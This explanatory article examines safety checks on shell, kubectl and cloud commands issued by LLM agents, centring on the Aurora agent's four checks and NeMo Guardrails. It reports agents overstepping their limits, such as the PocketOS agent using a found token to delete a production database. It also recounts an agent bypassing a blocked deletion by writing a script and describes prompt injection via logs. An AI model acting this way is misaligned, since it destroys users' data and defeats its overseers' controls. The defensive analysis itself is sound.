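# Safety checks on the shell, kubectl and cloud commands that LLM agents issue

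## How an agent's command reaches a server, a cluster or a cloud account

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Companies now use such agents to diagnose and repair live computer systems, where the agents run the same shell, kubectl (Kubernetes) and cloud commands as a human engineer. A command that deletes a database reaches the system the same way as one that restarts a stuck service, so some companies add automatic checks that block a command before it runs if it looks dangerous.

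### A deletion in April 2026

An agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described on X and then to ABC News how an AI agent from Cursor deleted the company's database (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment (the copy of a system where engineers try out changes) when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. This required an API token, a string that works as a password for programs. According to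 Crane's post, quoted at length in Raj's *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was intended only for adding and removing custom domains, but the agent used it to delete the database with a single request. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

Railway confirms the main points of this account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's API ran it as it would have run one from a deployment script. The token had account-wide access, the broadest that Railway offers. The API also deleted volumes immediately, while deletions made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since given the API the same delay. Crane believed that the volume's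 backups had also been deleted, but Railway says they were only no longer visible in the dashboard. The company restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

The agent's motive is less certain. Crane asked the agent why it did this and published the answer, and Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, rightly warns that Crane's account relies on that self-diagnosis. A model's explanation after the fact is also generated text and may not match what produced the command. The evidence for the token, the request and the deletion doesn't depend on that explanation.

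Fortune (2025) reported an earlier loss of this kind. In July 2025 the chief executive of Replit, another maker of coding agents, acknowledged that its agent had deleted data from a customer's production database.

### From a request to a changed resource

Say a user writes that the checkout service keeps crashing and asks the agent to find out why. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model this message and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool (here, a shell) and the command to run in it. The command doesn't run until the harness reads this text and starts a process. Most checks on commands happen after the model replies and before that process starts.

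If the harness proceeds with the command, the operating system starts a shell with the permissions of the user account that the harness runs under, and the shell starts the program that the command names. Some commands, such as deleting a local file, involve no other machine. For a cluster or cloud command, the program reads credentials from a configuration file or an environment variable and sends a request over the network to an API. The server behind the API checks the credentials, performs the operation and returns a response, which the program prints. The harness copies the printed text into the conversation as the tool result, and the model chooses its next call. One diagnosis can take dozens of these rounds.

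Kubernetes runs applications in containers across a cluster of machines, and kubectl is its command-line client. `kubectl get pods` lists the pods, the small groups of containers in which applications run, without changing anything. `kubectl delete deployment checkout` deletes the object that keeps the checkout service's pods running, along with the pods themselves. Similarly, in Amazon's cloud tool, `aws rds describe-db-instances` lists managed databases, while `aws rds delete-db-instance`, given a database's name and a choice about a final snapshot, deletes one. The shell handles all four commands the same way, by starting a program that sends a request and prints some text.

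The two classes are usually called read operations and mutating operations. Read operations are safer but not harmless. The PocketOS deletion, for example, began with an agent reading a file. A Kubernetes cluster stores passwords and tokens in objects called Secrets, and an agent allowed to read them can obtain credentials for other systems.

An agent also doesn't have to use the official client. Switch's *Access Control* explains that users can reach the Kubernetes API through kubectl, client libraries or direct web requests. At PocketOS, the agent sent its request with curl instead of Railway's command-line tool. Curl is a general-purpose program for web requests that engineers routinely use for harmless tasks.

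### What the credentials decide

A request to a Kubernetes cluster passes through three stages. Authentication establishes who is calling, authorisation determines whether that caller may perform this kind of action, and admission control applies the cluster's own rules to the particular request. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a rejection by any one admission controller stops the request; otherwise the server validates the object and writes it to its store.

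Most clusters use role-based access control (RBAC) for authorisation. A role lists verbs, such as get, list, create or delete, and the kinds of object they apply to. A binding attaches the role to a user or to a service account, which is an identity for software. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, roles can only add permissions and there are no "deny" rules, so an administrator who wants to keep an agent from deleting things has to make sure that no role bound to the agent grants the delete verb. A sample role on hamel.dev, called pod-reader, allows get, watch and list on pods. An agent with only that role can't delete anything, whichever program sends the request.

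Cloud providers call their equivalent identity and access management (IAM). Amazon's version does have explicit denials, which override any grant. Both systems attach permissions to the credential, so if a person, a nightly script and an agent hold the same token, the server treats them identically, as happened at Railway. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice of scope obvious and that the easiest path gave a token more access than the work required.

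The standard remedy is least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, points out that the cluster's own controllers don't get full administrator rights by default and argues for treating a model's tools the same way. Least privilege is harder to apply to repair work. In the comments under a post by Alexey Grigorev, a course provider whose database an agent had also deleted, one reader proposed giving the agent a read-only role. Another objected that a read-only role can't build or manage anything. The exchange ended with a suggestion to use two roles, a read-only one for the agent and a separate one for changes, which a human has to take on deliberately.

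Read-only access is sensible for an agent that only diagnoses problems. An agent that makes repairs unattended also needs some permissions to change resources, and RBAC and IAM can't distinguish a deletion that fixes an outage from one that causes an outage. Checks on individual commands are meant to make that distinction.

### Why an agent issues a dangerous command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's own coding agent, distinguishes four reasons.

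The most familiar failure is overeager action, in which the agent works towards the user's goal but goes past what the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the local copies. In an honest mistake, the agent has the facts wrong, such as when it takes a shared resource for a test resource, or someone else's job for the user's.

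In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Agents that investigate outages are exposed to this because they read logs, which often contain text that strangers typed. The last reason is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

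The PocketOS incident looks like overeager action combined with an honest mistake. Nobody had asked for a deletion, but the agent searched for a token to carry one out. If its later explanation is accurate, it also guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging.

Grigorev's case is closer to a pure mistake, which he and the agent shared. Nolan (2026) reported the loss for Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, and Grigorev goes through it step by step in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and records what it manages in a state file. The state file was missing on his new laptop, so Terraform began to create everything a second time. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates and leave production alone. Meanwhile, he copied over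 an archive from his old computer, and the agent unpacked the real production state file from it into the working folder. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy` to finish the clean-up, and Grigorev agreed, unaware that the state file had changed. The command removed the live database and the snapshots he had counted on, and Amazon took 24 hours to make a retained copy available to him.

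The text of that command would have been the same if the folder had still held the duplicates' state file. The resources it targeted depended on the state file, which the command does not mention. A check that reads only the command can refuse `terraform destroy` every time or allow it every time. Asking the human did not help here, because the human said yes.

People disagree about whom to blame for such losses. Grigorev blames himself. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that an Amazon Web Services outage followed changes that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding tool make; Amazon calls it user error. The answer makes little difference to the design of checks, because they have to stop the same command either way.

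### Where the checks sit

There are four common kinds of check, which differ mainly in the information available to them. [Aurora], an agent for operations work, runs all four on every command.

An input rail scans text before it reaches the model, mainly to find prompt injection. The model has not yet written a command at that point, so the rail cannot check for a deletion. It probably would not have helped PocketOS, where nobody has reported prompt injection.

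Signatures and policy lists are applied later, between the tool call and the shell. A signature is a fixed pattern, usually a regular expression, that matches known malicious commands. A policy list contains an organisation's own rules, either as a denylist of forbidden operations or an allowlist of permitted ones. Both kinds of check are fast and produce the same result every time, but neither takes account of what the user wanted. A pattern written for destructive kubectl commands would not have matched a web request to Railway. A denylist would have stopped the request only if it had an entry for that operation, while an allowlist would have stopped it unless curl was permitted in general.

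An LLM judge is a separate model call that determines whether a proposed command may run. It checks commands at the same point as the lists but can also receive the user's request, so it could in principle have detected that a routine staging task does not require deleting a volume. It might still have allowed the deletion. The extra call adds delay, and its decisions can be wrong.

As a request moves from the harness to the API server, its effect becomes clearer but its purpose becomes harder to determine. The harness has the user's own words, but if the agent wraps an operation in a script, a check on the command line may detect only the script's launch. The API server receives the exact operation, however the agent packaged it, but not the reason for it. Grigorev repeats a story from social media in which an agent, blocked from running a deletion command, wrote a program that did the same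 thing. The story is hearsay, but it fits his conclusion that access boundaries are stronger than command filters. Some products follow this approach, including Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which enforces limits outside the agent's environment.

### Error rates, and what happens when a check breaks

A check's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous commands that it lets through. Its false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless commands that it stops. Because the two rates have different denominators, equal rates can represent very different numbers of commands.

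Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands in a month, and 10 of them are dangerous. A check with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1% stops 9 of the dangerous commands and about 100 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve blocks is correct. A stricter check with a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 5% stops an average of 0.5 more dangerous commands per month, but also blocks about 400 more harmless ones.

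(Overall accuracy is useless as a measure here. A check that allows everything is right 99.9% of the time.)

If a person has to review each held command and eleven in twelve are harmless, that person will start approving commands without reading them, a habit that Anthropic calls approval fatigue. If nobody is there to review, a false block interrupts the repair. At a false-block rate of 1%, an agent that needs 50 harmless commands for a diagnosis has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one false block, assuming that the errors are independent. The miss rate is also hard to measure, because a month of traffic in this example contains only ten dangerous commands.

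The check can also break, for example when the judge's model times out or a file of patterns fails to load. A check that fails closed then blocks every command, and one that fails open lets every command through. If the check in the example, at its original settings, is down for a random 1% of commands, failing closed nearly doubles the false-block rate, from 1% to 1.99%. Failing open raises the miss rate from 10% to 10.9%, or about one extra missed command a year.

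Those numbers favor failing open only under the assumption that the check fails at random. The network fault that cuts off the judge may be the one the agent is trying to repair, so the check may be missing just when the agent is issuing its riskiest commands. An attacker who can make the check fail also raises its miss rate to 100% for as long as the failure lasts. Failing closed is risky in the same outage too, because it can leave the agent stuck halfway through a repair, unable to run even the command that would undo its last step.

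## Aurora, which puts every command through four checks

Aurora is an open-source agent that investigates outages. Arvo AI, a company in Montreal, publishes it under the Apache 2.0 licence, and organisations run it on their own servers. According to Arvo AI's *Aurora*, the front page of the project's code repository, an investigation starts when a monitoring tool such as PagerDuty or Datadog sends an alert. The agent chooses from more than 30 tools to query cloud accounts and clusters and to read logs and recent deployments. It then writes up a root cause and suggests repairs. Engineers can also question it in a chat window.

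Some of Aurora's tools are narrow, such as one that lists virtual machines. An older version of Arvo AI's documentation also describes three broad tools, one each for kubectl commands, bash and the cloud providers' command-line clients. It describes a read-only "ask" mode, which withholds certain tools by name, and an "agent" mode with full access. Filtering tools by name can't separate reading from deleting when one kubectl tool does both, so in agent mode Aurora also needs to check the command itself.

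Three of Aurora's four checks run on each command, and the other, the input rail, runs once per user message. The details below describe the software as of June 2026.

### The order of the checks

According to Arvo AI's *Command Safety*, the first check is the input rail, which uses NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. Before the agent starts work, the rail screens the user's latest message for prompt injection, social engineering and attempts to change the model's role. If it detects any of these, Aurora aborts the whole turn and no tool runs.

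Singh writes in *AI Agent kubectl Safety*, first posted on Arvo AI's site, that an attacker can hide instructions in alerts, runbooks and chat messages as well as in logs. Arvo AI describes the rail as a check on the human's message and mentions no check on tool results. An instruction planted in a pod's log therefore probably reaches the agent unscreened, and the later checks have to catch any command the agent issues because of it.

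The next check is the organisation's command policy, which compares the text of the proposed command with regular expressions that administrators write in a web interface. Aurora applies the denylist first. If the organisation has also switched on an allowlist, the command must match one of its rules to proceed. Arvo AI's examples are a ban on `kubectl delete` in production and a rule that permits only systemctl verbs (systemctl starts and stops Linux services) on one group of servers. The check has no effect if the organisation has written no lists.

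The signature matcher also works on the text alone. Its patterns imitate those in commercial security monitoring, and Aurora adds 37 rules, according to its repository page, from SigmaHQ, a community collection of threat-detection rules. The patterns cover reverse shells (connections that give an attacker a command line), credential theft, cryptocurrency miners, attempts to evade security tools, and misuse of programs that come with the operating system. Each rule carries the identifier of a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods.

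The last check is an LLM judge, which Arvo AI adapted from PurpleLlama, Meta's open-source security project for language models. It receives the command and the context of the user's request, and returns yes or no on whether the command is inherently dangerous, given what the user asked for.

Any of the four checks can block a command, and none can overrule another. A command that the judge would approve is still blocked if it matches the denylist. The order of the three command checks therefore has no effect on which commands run, at least while all of them are working. It affects only the delay and which check a block is attributed to.

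Arvo AI's pages differ slightly on what the four checks are. In *Automated Incident Remediation*, Casarotto-Dinning, the company's chief executive, also describes four, but his are signatures, the organisation's policy, the judge and a "session-taint check". In security, taint usually means a mark on data from an untrusted source that restricts what may happen afterwards. A check like that could help with the planted log line, but he doesn't explain how Aurora's version works. *Environment Variables*, the settings reference, has only three checks because it leaves out the organisation's lists.

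The one documented exception is for commands that the calling code marks as trusted. According to a comment in Aurora's code, which Singh quotes, the signature matcher and the judge run automatically on all other commands. Arvo AI reserves the mark for internal operations that it considers safe, so "every command" means every command that the agent issues.

### What a block returns, and what the log keeps

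For most shell commands, a block returns exit code 126 and an error message that begins "Blocked by safety guardrail" and gives a reason. Unix shells conventionally use 126 for a program that exists but can't run, so the agent gets a block in the same form as an ordinary failure. Two tools, one for kubectl on a customer's own clusters and one for remote logins over the Tailscale network, instead return structured data with a code for the check that blocked the command: `POLICY_DENIED` for the lists, `SIGNATURE_MATCHED` for the signatures and `SAFETY_BLOCKED` for the judge. When the input rail trips, the agent refuses the request and makes no tool call.

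The loop presumably continues, with the error as the tool result. A clear reason may lead the agent to choose a safer command or return to the user. The agent may also try to get the same outcome with different wording, as in the story that Grigorev repeated about a blocked deletion. Unlike the lists and signatures, the judge may make a new mistake on each attempt. If it missed 10% of dangerous commands and its errors were independent, an agent that tried three versions of a deletion would get at least one through about 27% of the time.

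According to Casarotto-Dinning, Aurora denies any command that fails a check during an autonomous background run, and only a person working with the agent interactively can approve a risky action. He doesn't specify which checks that person can override. Singh expects approval fatigue here too, since an agent that handles 50 alerts a week produces dozens of prompts.

Aurora adds a log entry each time it blocks a command. The entry contains a SHA-256 fingerprint of the command (a fixed-length code computed from its text) rather than the command itself, plus the matching rule or attack technique if there is one. Aurora can also send these events to an organisation's security monitoring system.

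Arvo AI gives no reason for the fingerprint, but it keeps passwords and tokens typed into a command out of the log. It also means that nobody can tell from the log alone whether a block was correct. A reviewer who suspects a particular command can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the log, but one extra space changes the fingerprint completely. To estimate the false-block rate, the organisation would have to match the log against a separate record of what the agent did. Singh recommends keeping transcripts that link the agent's reasoning to its tool calls and their output, which would serve this purpose. The miss rate is even harder to estimate, because a log of blocks doesn't record the dangerous commands that got through.

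### The delay over 40 commands

Arvo AI says the signature matcher takes about 5 milliseconds per command and the judge takes roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds. For an investigation of 40 commands that pass every check, the two add about 8 to 20 seconds in total, nearly all of it from the judge.

This sum leaves out the organisation's lists and the input rail, for which Arvo AI gives no figures. The lists should add very little time, since they are also regular expressions. The rail makes a model call, but only once per user message. The sum also assumes that the commands run one after another. Aurora can optionally run several read-only sub-agents in parallel, and their waits would overlap.

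Twenty seconds is a tolerable delay for most investigations. If we assume the agent's model takes 5 seconds to choose each command, choosing 40 commands takes 200 seconds, and the checks add 4% to 10% to that. An agent can take at most 240 reasoning steps by default, according to the settings reference, so even if every step issued a command, the signatures and the judge would add at most about two minutes.

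Running the fast signature checks before the judge saves little time, because the only commands that skip the judge are those that match a signature and are blocked. Every harmless command still has to go through the judge, and nearly all of an agent's commands are harmless.

### Five commands for a problem in staging

In this constructed example, an engineer asks Aurora why the checkout pods in staging keep restarting. The organisation has no allowlist, and its denylist has one rule, which forbids `kubectl delete` in production. The agent is in full-access mode, and its credentials permit all the operations below. The question is ordinary, so the input rail should let it through. The agent then proposes five commands.

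| Proposed command | Organisation's rule | Signatures | What remains for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the pods in staging | No match | No match expected | Harmless, and needed for the answer |
| Read the checkout pods' logs | No match | No match expected | Harmless, and needed for the answer |
| Restart the checkout deployment | No match | No match expected | Debatable, since the user asked for a cause |
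| Delete the staging namespace with kubectl | No match, because the target is staging | No match expected | Dangerous, but in the environment the user named |
| Delete a production database with Amazon's client | No match, because the command isn't kubectl | No match expected | Dangerous and unrelated to the request |

The second column follows from the wording of the rule. The third is an inference from the kinds of attack that Arvo AI says its signatures cover. An administrator's deletion, made with the official client and valid credentials, isn't a reverse shell, a miner or any of the other attacks listed. One of Aurora's patterns might still match it, since Arvo AI's page describes categories and doesn't list each rule. But malware signatures are written to recognise attackers' tools, and these deletions use the same tools as the repair.

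Both deletions therefore pass the earlier checks, and only the judge can stop them. The whole system's miss rate on these two commands is the same as the judge's.

The production database is probably the easier of the two cases if the command contains the word "production", since nothing in the request concerns a database. If the database has a name like `checkout-db-2`, the command contains no sign that customers depend on it, and a model might mistake the command for part of the clean-up in staging. The documented inputs to the judge are the command and the request's context. Arvo AI doesn't mention giving it an inventory of which resources belong to which environment, although Aurora keeps a dependency graph of the infrastructure for the agent's own use.

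Deleting the staging namespace is harder to judge. A namespace is a named partition of a cluster, and deleting it removes everything inside, including the deployments, the stored passwords and often the data. A competent model would probably block this for a user who only asked a question. But the user did mention staging, engineers sometimes wipe and rebuild a broken test environment, and nothing in the command shows that another team has three weeks of test data in the namespace.

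The restart shows that the question put to the judge is ambiguous. Restarting a deployment replaces its pods, which is routine, and Casarotto-Dinning places it in a low-to-medium risk class that can run automatically behind a policy gate. A judge that applied "inherently dangerous" literally would probably let the restart run. But the user had asked for an explanation, and replacing the pods can destroy the logs and state that would have supplied one. A judge that checked whether the user wanted the restart would stop it. Arvo AI mentions both danger and the user's request in its published description but doesn't say how much weight the request carries.

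The organisation could rely much less on the judge by writing more rules. Denylist entries for deleting namespaces and managed databases would block both deletions regardless of the judge's answer. An allowlist of read operations would block both deletions and the restart. The existing rule can also miss commands, because a regular expression matches only the command's text. If kubectl takes its target cluster from a configuration file, the word "production" may not appear in the command.

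The sandbox around Aurora's commands doesn't help here either. Singh says commands run in a separate pod, with the agent's secrets stripped from the environment and short-lived cloud credentials issued for each call. (He says the separate pod is the default for Kubernetes deployments, but the settings reference lists pod isolation as off by default, so an administrator should check.) These measures protect the agent's own machine and limit what a hijacked command can steal. But a deletion leaves the sandbox as a normal request with a valid credential, and the cloud provider carries it out. Singh calls this problem "right action, wrong target" and recommends read-only access by default, awareness of dependencies and human approval for destructive changes, none of which is among the four checks.

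### When the judge can't answer

The judge fails closed, and Aurora treats a failure to establish the user's context like any other error. The input rail also fails closed.

Both are on by default and need a working model from the moment Aurora starts. If Aurora can't reach a model, it blocks every shell command, including the one that lists the pods. This can happen while the agent itself is working normally, because an administrator can give the judge a different model from a different provider. A missing key or a firewall rule can then cut off only the judge. In the staging example, such a fault would block both deletions, but also the two reads that would have answered the engineer's question.

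Arvo AI advises setting `GUARDRAILS_ENABLED` to false in environments that can't reach any model. This turns off the input rail, the judge and the signature matcher, even though the matcher needs no model and takes 5 milliseconds. A second setting removes the SigmaHQ rules and keeps the hand-written ones, but Arvo AI documents no setting that keeps the matcher running without the judge. An operator whose judge is down must therefore either go without shell commands or allow them with only the organisation's lists to check them.

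Using a local model as the judge is a better option for anyone who can plan ahead. Aurora supports Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, and Arvo AI suggests the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the judge. A local judge keeps working without an internet connection, as long as the outage doesn't also affect the machine it runs on.

The judge can also be reachable and still fail to answer. If it is a reasoning model, it writes out intermediate steps before its yes or no, and both count toward the same limit on output tokens (units of text). If the steps reach the limit first, the response comes back empty, which Aurora treats as a block.

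Such a block is unrelated to whether the command is dangerous. It may well be more common for long or unusual commands, which give a reasoning model more to work through, but Arvo AI gives no figures. If 2% of the judge's answers came back empty, independently of one another, an investigation of 40 commands would have about a 55% chance of having at least one command blocked this way.

Arvo AI also says a reasoning model adds 2 to 5 seconds per message. If that delay applies to every call to the judge, 40 commands take another 80 to 200 seconds, and the checks can take as long as the agent's own work. The company recommends small, fast models without a reasoning step, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This makes sense for speed and price, but it leaves the hardest decision in the sequence, the one about the staging namespace, to some of the weakest models on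 offer.

### Why the lists have their own switch

The server setting `GUARDRAILS_ENABLED` does not affect the organisation's lists. Aurora applies these lists whenever an organisation has configured any, and administrators manage them in the web interface.

Arvo AI doesn't explain why the switches are separate, but there are two likely reasons. The lists don't need a model, so there is no reason to turn them off during a model outage. The lists and the server's settings may also be managed by different people. With separate switches, someone who edits the settings to get a stuck agent moving can't accidentally cancel someone else's rule against deleting things in production.

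How much this protects depends on what is in the lists. With the guardrails off, all five commands in the staging example would run, because the organisation's only rule matches none of them. A tight allowlist would still restrict the agent to approved operations, even with every other check disabled. Organisations therefore have good reason to write their lists without relying on the judge.

In its documentation, Arvo AI specifies that the two model-based checks fail closed, but not what happens if Aurora can't load the lists from the database.

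### When the judge is the agent's own model

An administrator can choose the judge's model with the `GUARDRAILS_LLM_MODEL` setting. According to Arvo AI's command-safety page, if the setting is empty, the judge uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on installations that send their requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models with one key. On any other installation, it uses the main model, which also runs the chat agent. OpenRouter is the default route, so an untouched installation should use a different model for the judge than for the chat agent. However, the settings reference lists the main model as the default without mentioning the OpenRouter exception, so filling in the setting is safer than relying on either page.

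Background investigations have a separate setting for the agent's model, which defaults to Claude Haiku 4.5 to save money. With the default single-agent setup, the agent and the judge therefore share a model mainly in interactive chat, where a person is present, on installations that don't use OpenRouter.

Sharing a model matters because the only dangerous commands the judge receives are those the agent has issued. Suppose the main model tends to treat anything called "staging" as disposable. That tendency leads it to issue the command to delete the namespace, and the same model will probably have the same tendency as the judge. It could then miss a much larger share of its own mistakes than of a general collection of dangerous commands.

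The judge doesn't share all of the agent's errors, because it works from a different prompt, with a narrower question and without the agent's long conversation. If a planted log line has misled the agent, the judge may not receive that line and can assess the command on its merits. This benefit comes from the separate input, so it holds even when the judge and the agent use the same model.

Sharing a model also means that the organisation pays for a call to its main model on every command. If that is a reasoning model, as many of the stronger ones are, leaving the setting empty leads to the slow and sometimes empty answers that Arvo AI warns about. However, failing closed causes little extra disruption when the shared model is down, because the agent can't propose commands then either.

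The alternative, a small judge from another provider, is less likely to repeat the agent's particular mistakes but may make more of its own. Finding out which of the two misses fewer dangerous commands would take measurement. As of June 2026, neither the command-safety page nor the repository's front page gives a miss rate or a false-block rate for any judge, or for the four checks together. A single published figure wouldn't settle the question, because each organisation can choose its own judge and write its own lists.

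An organisation could test its own setup by collecting commands from past investigations, adding dangerous ones, and running them all through each candidate judge. The test needs a fairly large number of dangerous commands, because even if a judge stops all 60 out of 60, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still about 5%. That bound also assumes that the 60 resemble the dangerous commands the organisation's agent will issue by mistake.

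## NeMo Guardrails and the check on incoming text

Aurora's input rail runs on NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit for putting checks around a language model. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds of rail. The two most common are input rails, which screen the user's message before the model receives it, and output rails, which screen the model's reply. Retrieval rails filter documents fetched for the model, dialog rails steer the conversation, and execution rails cover tool calls and their results.

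### Asking a model for a yes or a no

The simplest input rail uses a second prompt to check each incoming message. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes a template, written by the developer, that contains a question and a blank for the message. The rail fills in the blank and sends the whole text to a model, which returns a one-word answer. If the answer is yes, the toolkit returns a fixed refusal without passing the message to the main model, so an agent makes no tool calls.

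An empty answer also blocks the message, as it does in Aurora. For reasoning models, NVIDIA recommends raising the token limit, which is 1,024 by default.

NVIDIA describes its sample templates as starting points only, and an operations team should treat them that way. The stricter sample for user messages lists ten grounds for blocking. One covers any message that contains code or asks the model to execute code, and another covers garbled language. If an engineer pastes a failing command and asks the agent to run it again, the message meets the first condition. A pasted crash report might meet the second.

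The wording of the template also strongly affects the error rates. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious prompts, compared four templates on about 10,000 texts, some harmless and some with injections hidden in other content. Detection ranged from 11%, with 1.4% of harmless texts flagged, to 93%, with 18.9% flagged. The template with the highest detection rate told the model to act as a security analyst. It flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from one benchmark, which makes it unusable on real mail.

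### Small trained detectors

The other form of input rail uses a small model to score the text, without a template, and blocks any text that scores above a threshold. NVIDIA's toolkit includes such detectors for jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to ignore its own rules. Jailbreaks overlap with prompt injection.

Two of them use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, which is higher for random characters than for ordinary prose. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes the first rule, which divides the length of the message by its perplexity and flags any result above 89.79. A message of length 1,800 scores 90 and gets flagged if its perplexity is 20, but scores 45 and passes if its perplexity is 40. On NVIDIA's data, this rule catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of other texts.

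The second rule checks for very high perplexity at the start or end of a message, a sign of the machine-generated gibberish that some attacks attach to a prompt. It caught 49 of 50 such attacks and flagged 0.04% of harmless texts, but an injection in plain English doesn't contain the gibberish it detects. NVIDIA warns that both rules produce significantly more false positives on text that isn't English, including code. This makes them a poor fit for messages full of commands.

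NVIDIA also offers a trained detector. It converts the message into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text) and passes that to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* describes the training data as three open datasets, cleaned and combined.

A developer can change a self-check by editing a sentence, while changing a trained detector requires new training data. The detector's score, however, lets an operator choose a threshold and measure the trade-offs. Even a small detector can be slower than an LLM judge. NVIDIA's perplexity rules take about 115 milliseconds on a GPU but about two seconds on a CPU, which is longer than Aurora's LLM judge takes.

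### Text that never passes through the rail

A rail that screens only the user's latest message checks what the engineer writes, though the engineer is the least likely source of an attack. It misses text planted in logs, alerts and tickets. An outsider can often plant such text by sending a request to a public web server or writing to customer support.

NVIDIA's documentation acknowledges this gap. *Agent Middleware* describes a component that runs the input rails before every model call, including calls in the middle of an agent's loop. The rails skip messages that carry tool results, and they don't inspect the arguments of tool calls. *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* adds that the toolkit trusts tool results by default. In its demonstration, a customer lookup returns a threatening phrase in place of a customer number. The phrase appears in the final answer when only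 an input rail is active, but the user gets a refusal when an output rail is added.

NVIDIA therefore recommends output rails. These help with a chatbot, where the harm is in the reply, but an operations agent has already run its commands by the time it writes its final reply. Output rails also run on intermediate steps, but a tool call often comes with no text, and NVIDIA warns that a self-check may flag the empty text as unsafe. As a workaround, NVIDIA suggests turning the output rails off.

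A newer, opt-in experimental engine has two rails for tool traffic. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, one checks that each call names a declared tool and that the arguments fit the tool's schema, a formal description of what the tool accepts. The other checks that each result belongs to an earlier call and is well formed. Neither rail examines what the text means. A typical shell tool accepts any string as a command, so a call that deletes a namespace fits the schema as well as one that lists pods.

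These rails fail closed while running, but a typo in a rail's name can switch them off. The toolkit then falls back to the older engine, without the tool rails, and logs only a warning.

Developers can close the gap by building the check themselves. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* shows an endpoint that returns a verdict on a message a program posts to it, so a harness could submit every tool result. (CARE, an experiment that runs different guards on the same commands, applies NeMo to the commands themselves.) Arvo AI doesn't say whether Aurora's rail also screens the alert that starts an investigation.

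### A warning instead of a refusal

In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code uses a probe to scan file contents, web pages, shell output and responses from external tools before they enter the agent's context. If a text resembles a prompt injection, the probe passes it on with a warning to treat it as suspect and follow the user's request, and the turn continues.

False alarms do much less harm if a rail issues a warning instead of ending the turn. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per tool result and independent errors, about a third of diagnoses that read 40 tool results would contain at least one false alarm. A rail that ended the turn would stop all of those diagnoses, whereas a warning would make the agent slightly more cautious.

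The agent still receives the hostile text and may follow it despite the warning. Anthropic therefore has a second model judge the agent's actions, and withholds tool results from that judge so that a planted instruction can't mislead both. Anthropic publishes error rates for the judge but not for the probe alone, so outsiders can't tell how many injections the probe catches.

### How often detectors flag harmless text

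Screening tool results is practical only if the detector rarely flags harmless ones. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured how often fifteen detectors raised false alarms on two benchmarks of simulated agent tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and Slack, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu replayed the tool calls that solve each task, with no model and no attack, so every flag was a false alarm.

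ProtectAI v2, a small open detector, flagged 30.1% of results on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench. Because a single flag is enough to stop a task, it would have stopped 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a banking tool's confirmation that a password had changed. The two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 each flagged at most 0.6% of results on either benchmark.

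Results on ordinary prose would not have revealed this. ProtectAI v2 flags only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails.

Liu then added attacks and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless results. On AgentDojo, the best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of injections, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, and ProtectAI v2 caught 0.5%. PIGuard caught 95.1% on a third benchmark, BIPIA, and 2.1% on AgentDojo. PIGuard's makers had trained it on material from BIPIA. Liu concludes that detectors work mainly on text that is similar in form to their training data.

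Liu also tested the self-check approach by giving two general-purpose models the user's request and each tool result. The models caught 54% to 78% of injections at the same false-alarm rate, fewer than the best trained detectors. All of these detection rates would probably be lower in real use, because the test attacks were fixed and a real attacker can adapt to the detector. The benchmarks also contain tidy records instead of server logs, so an operations team would have to repeat the measurement on its own agent's tool results.

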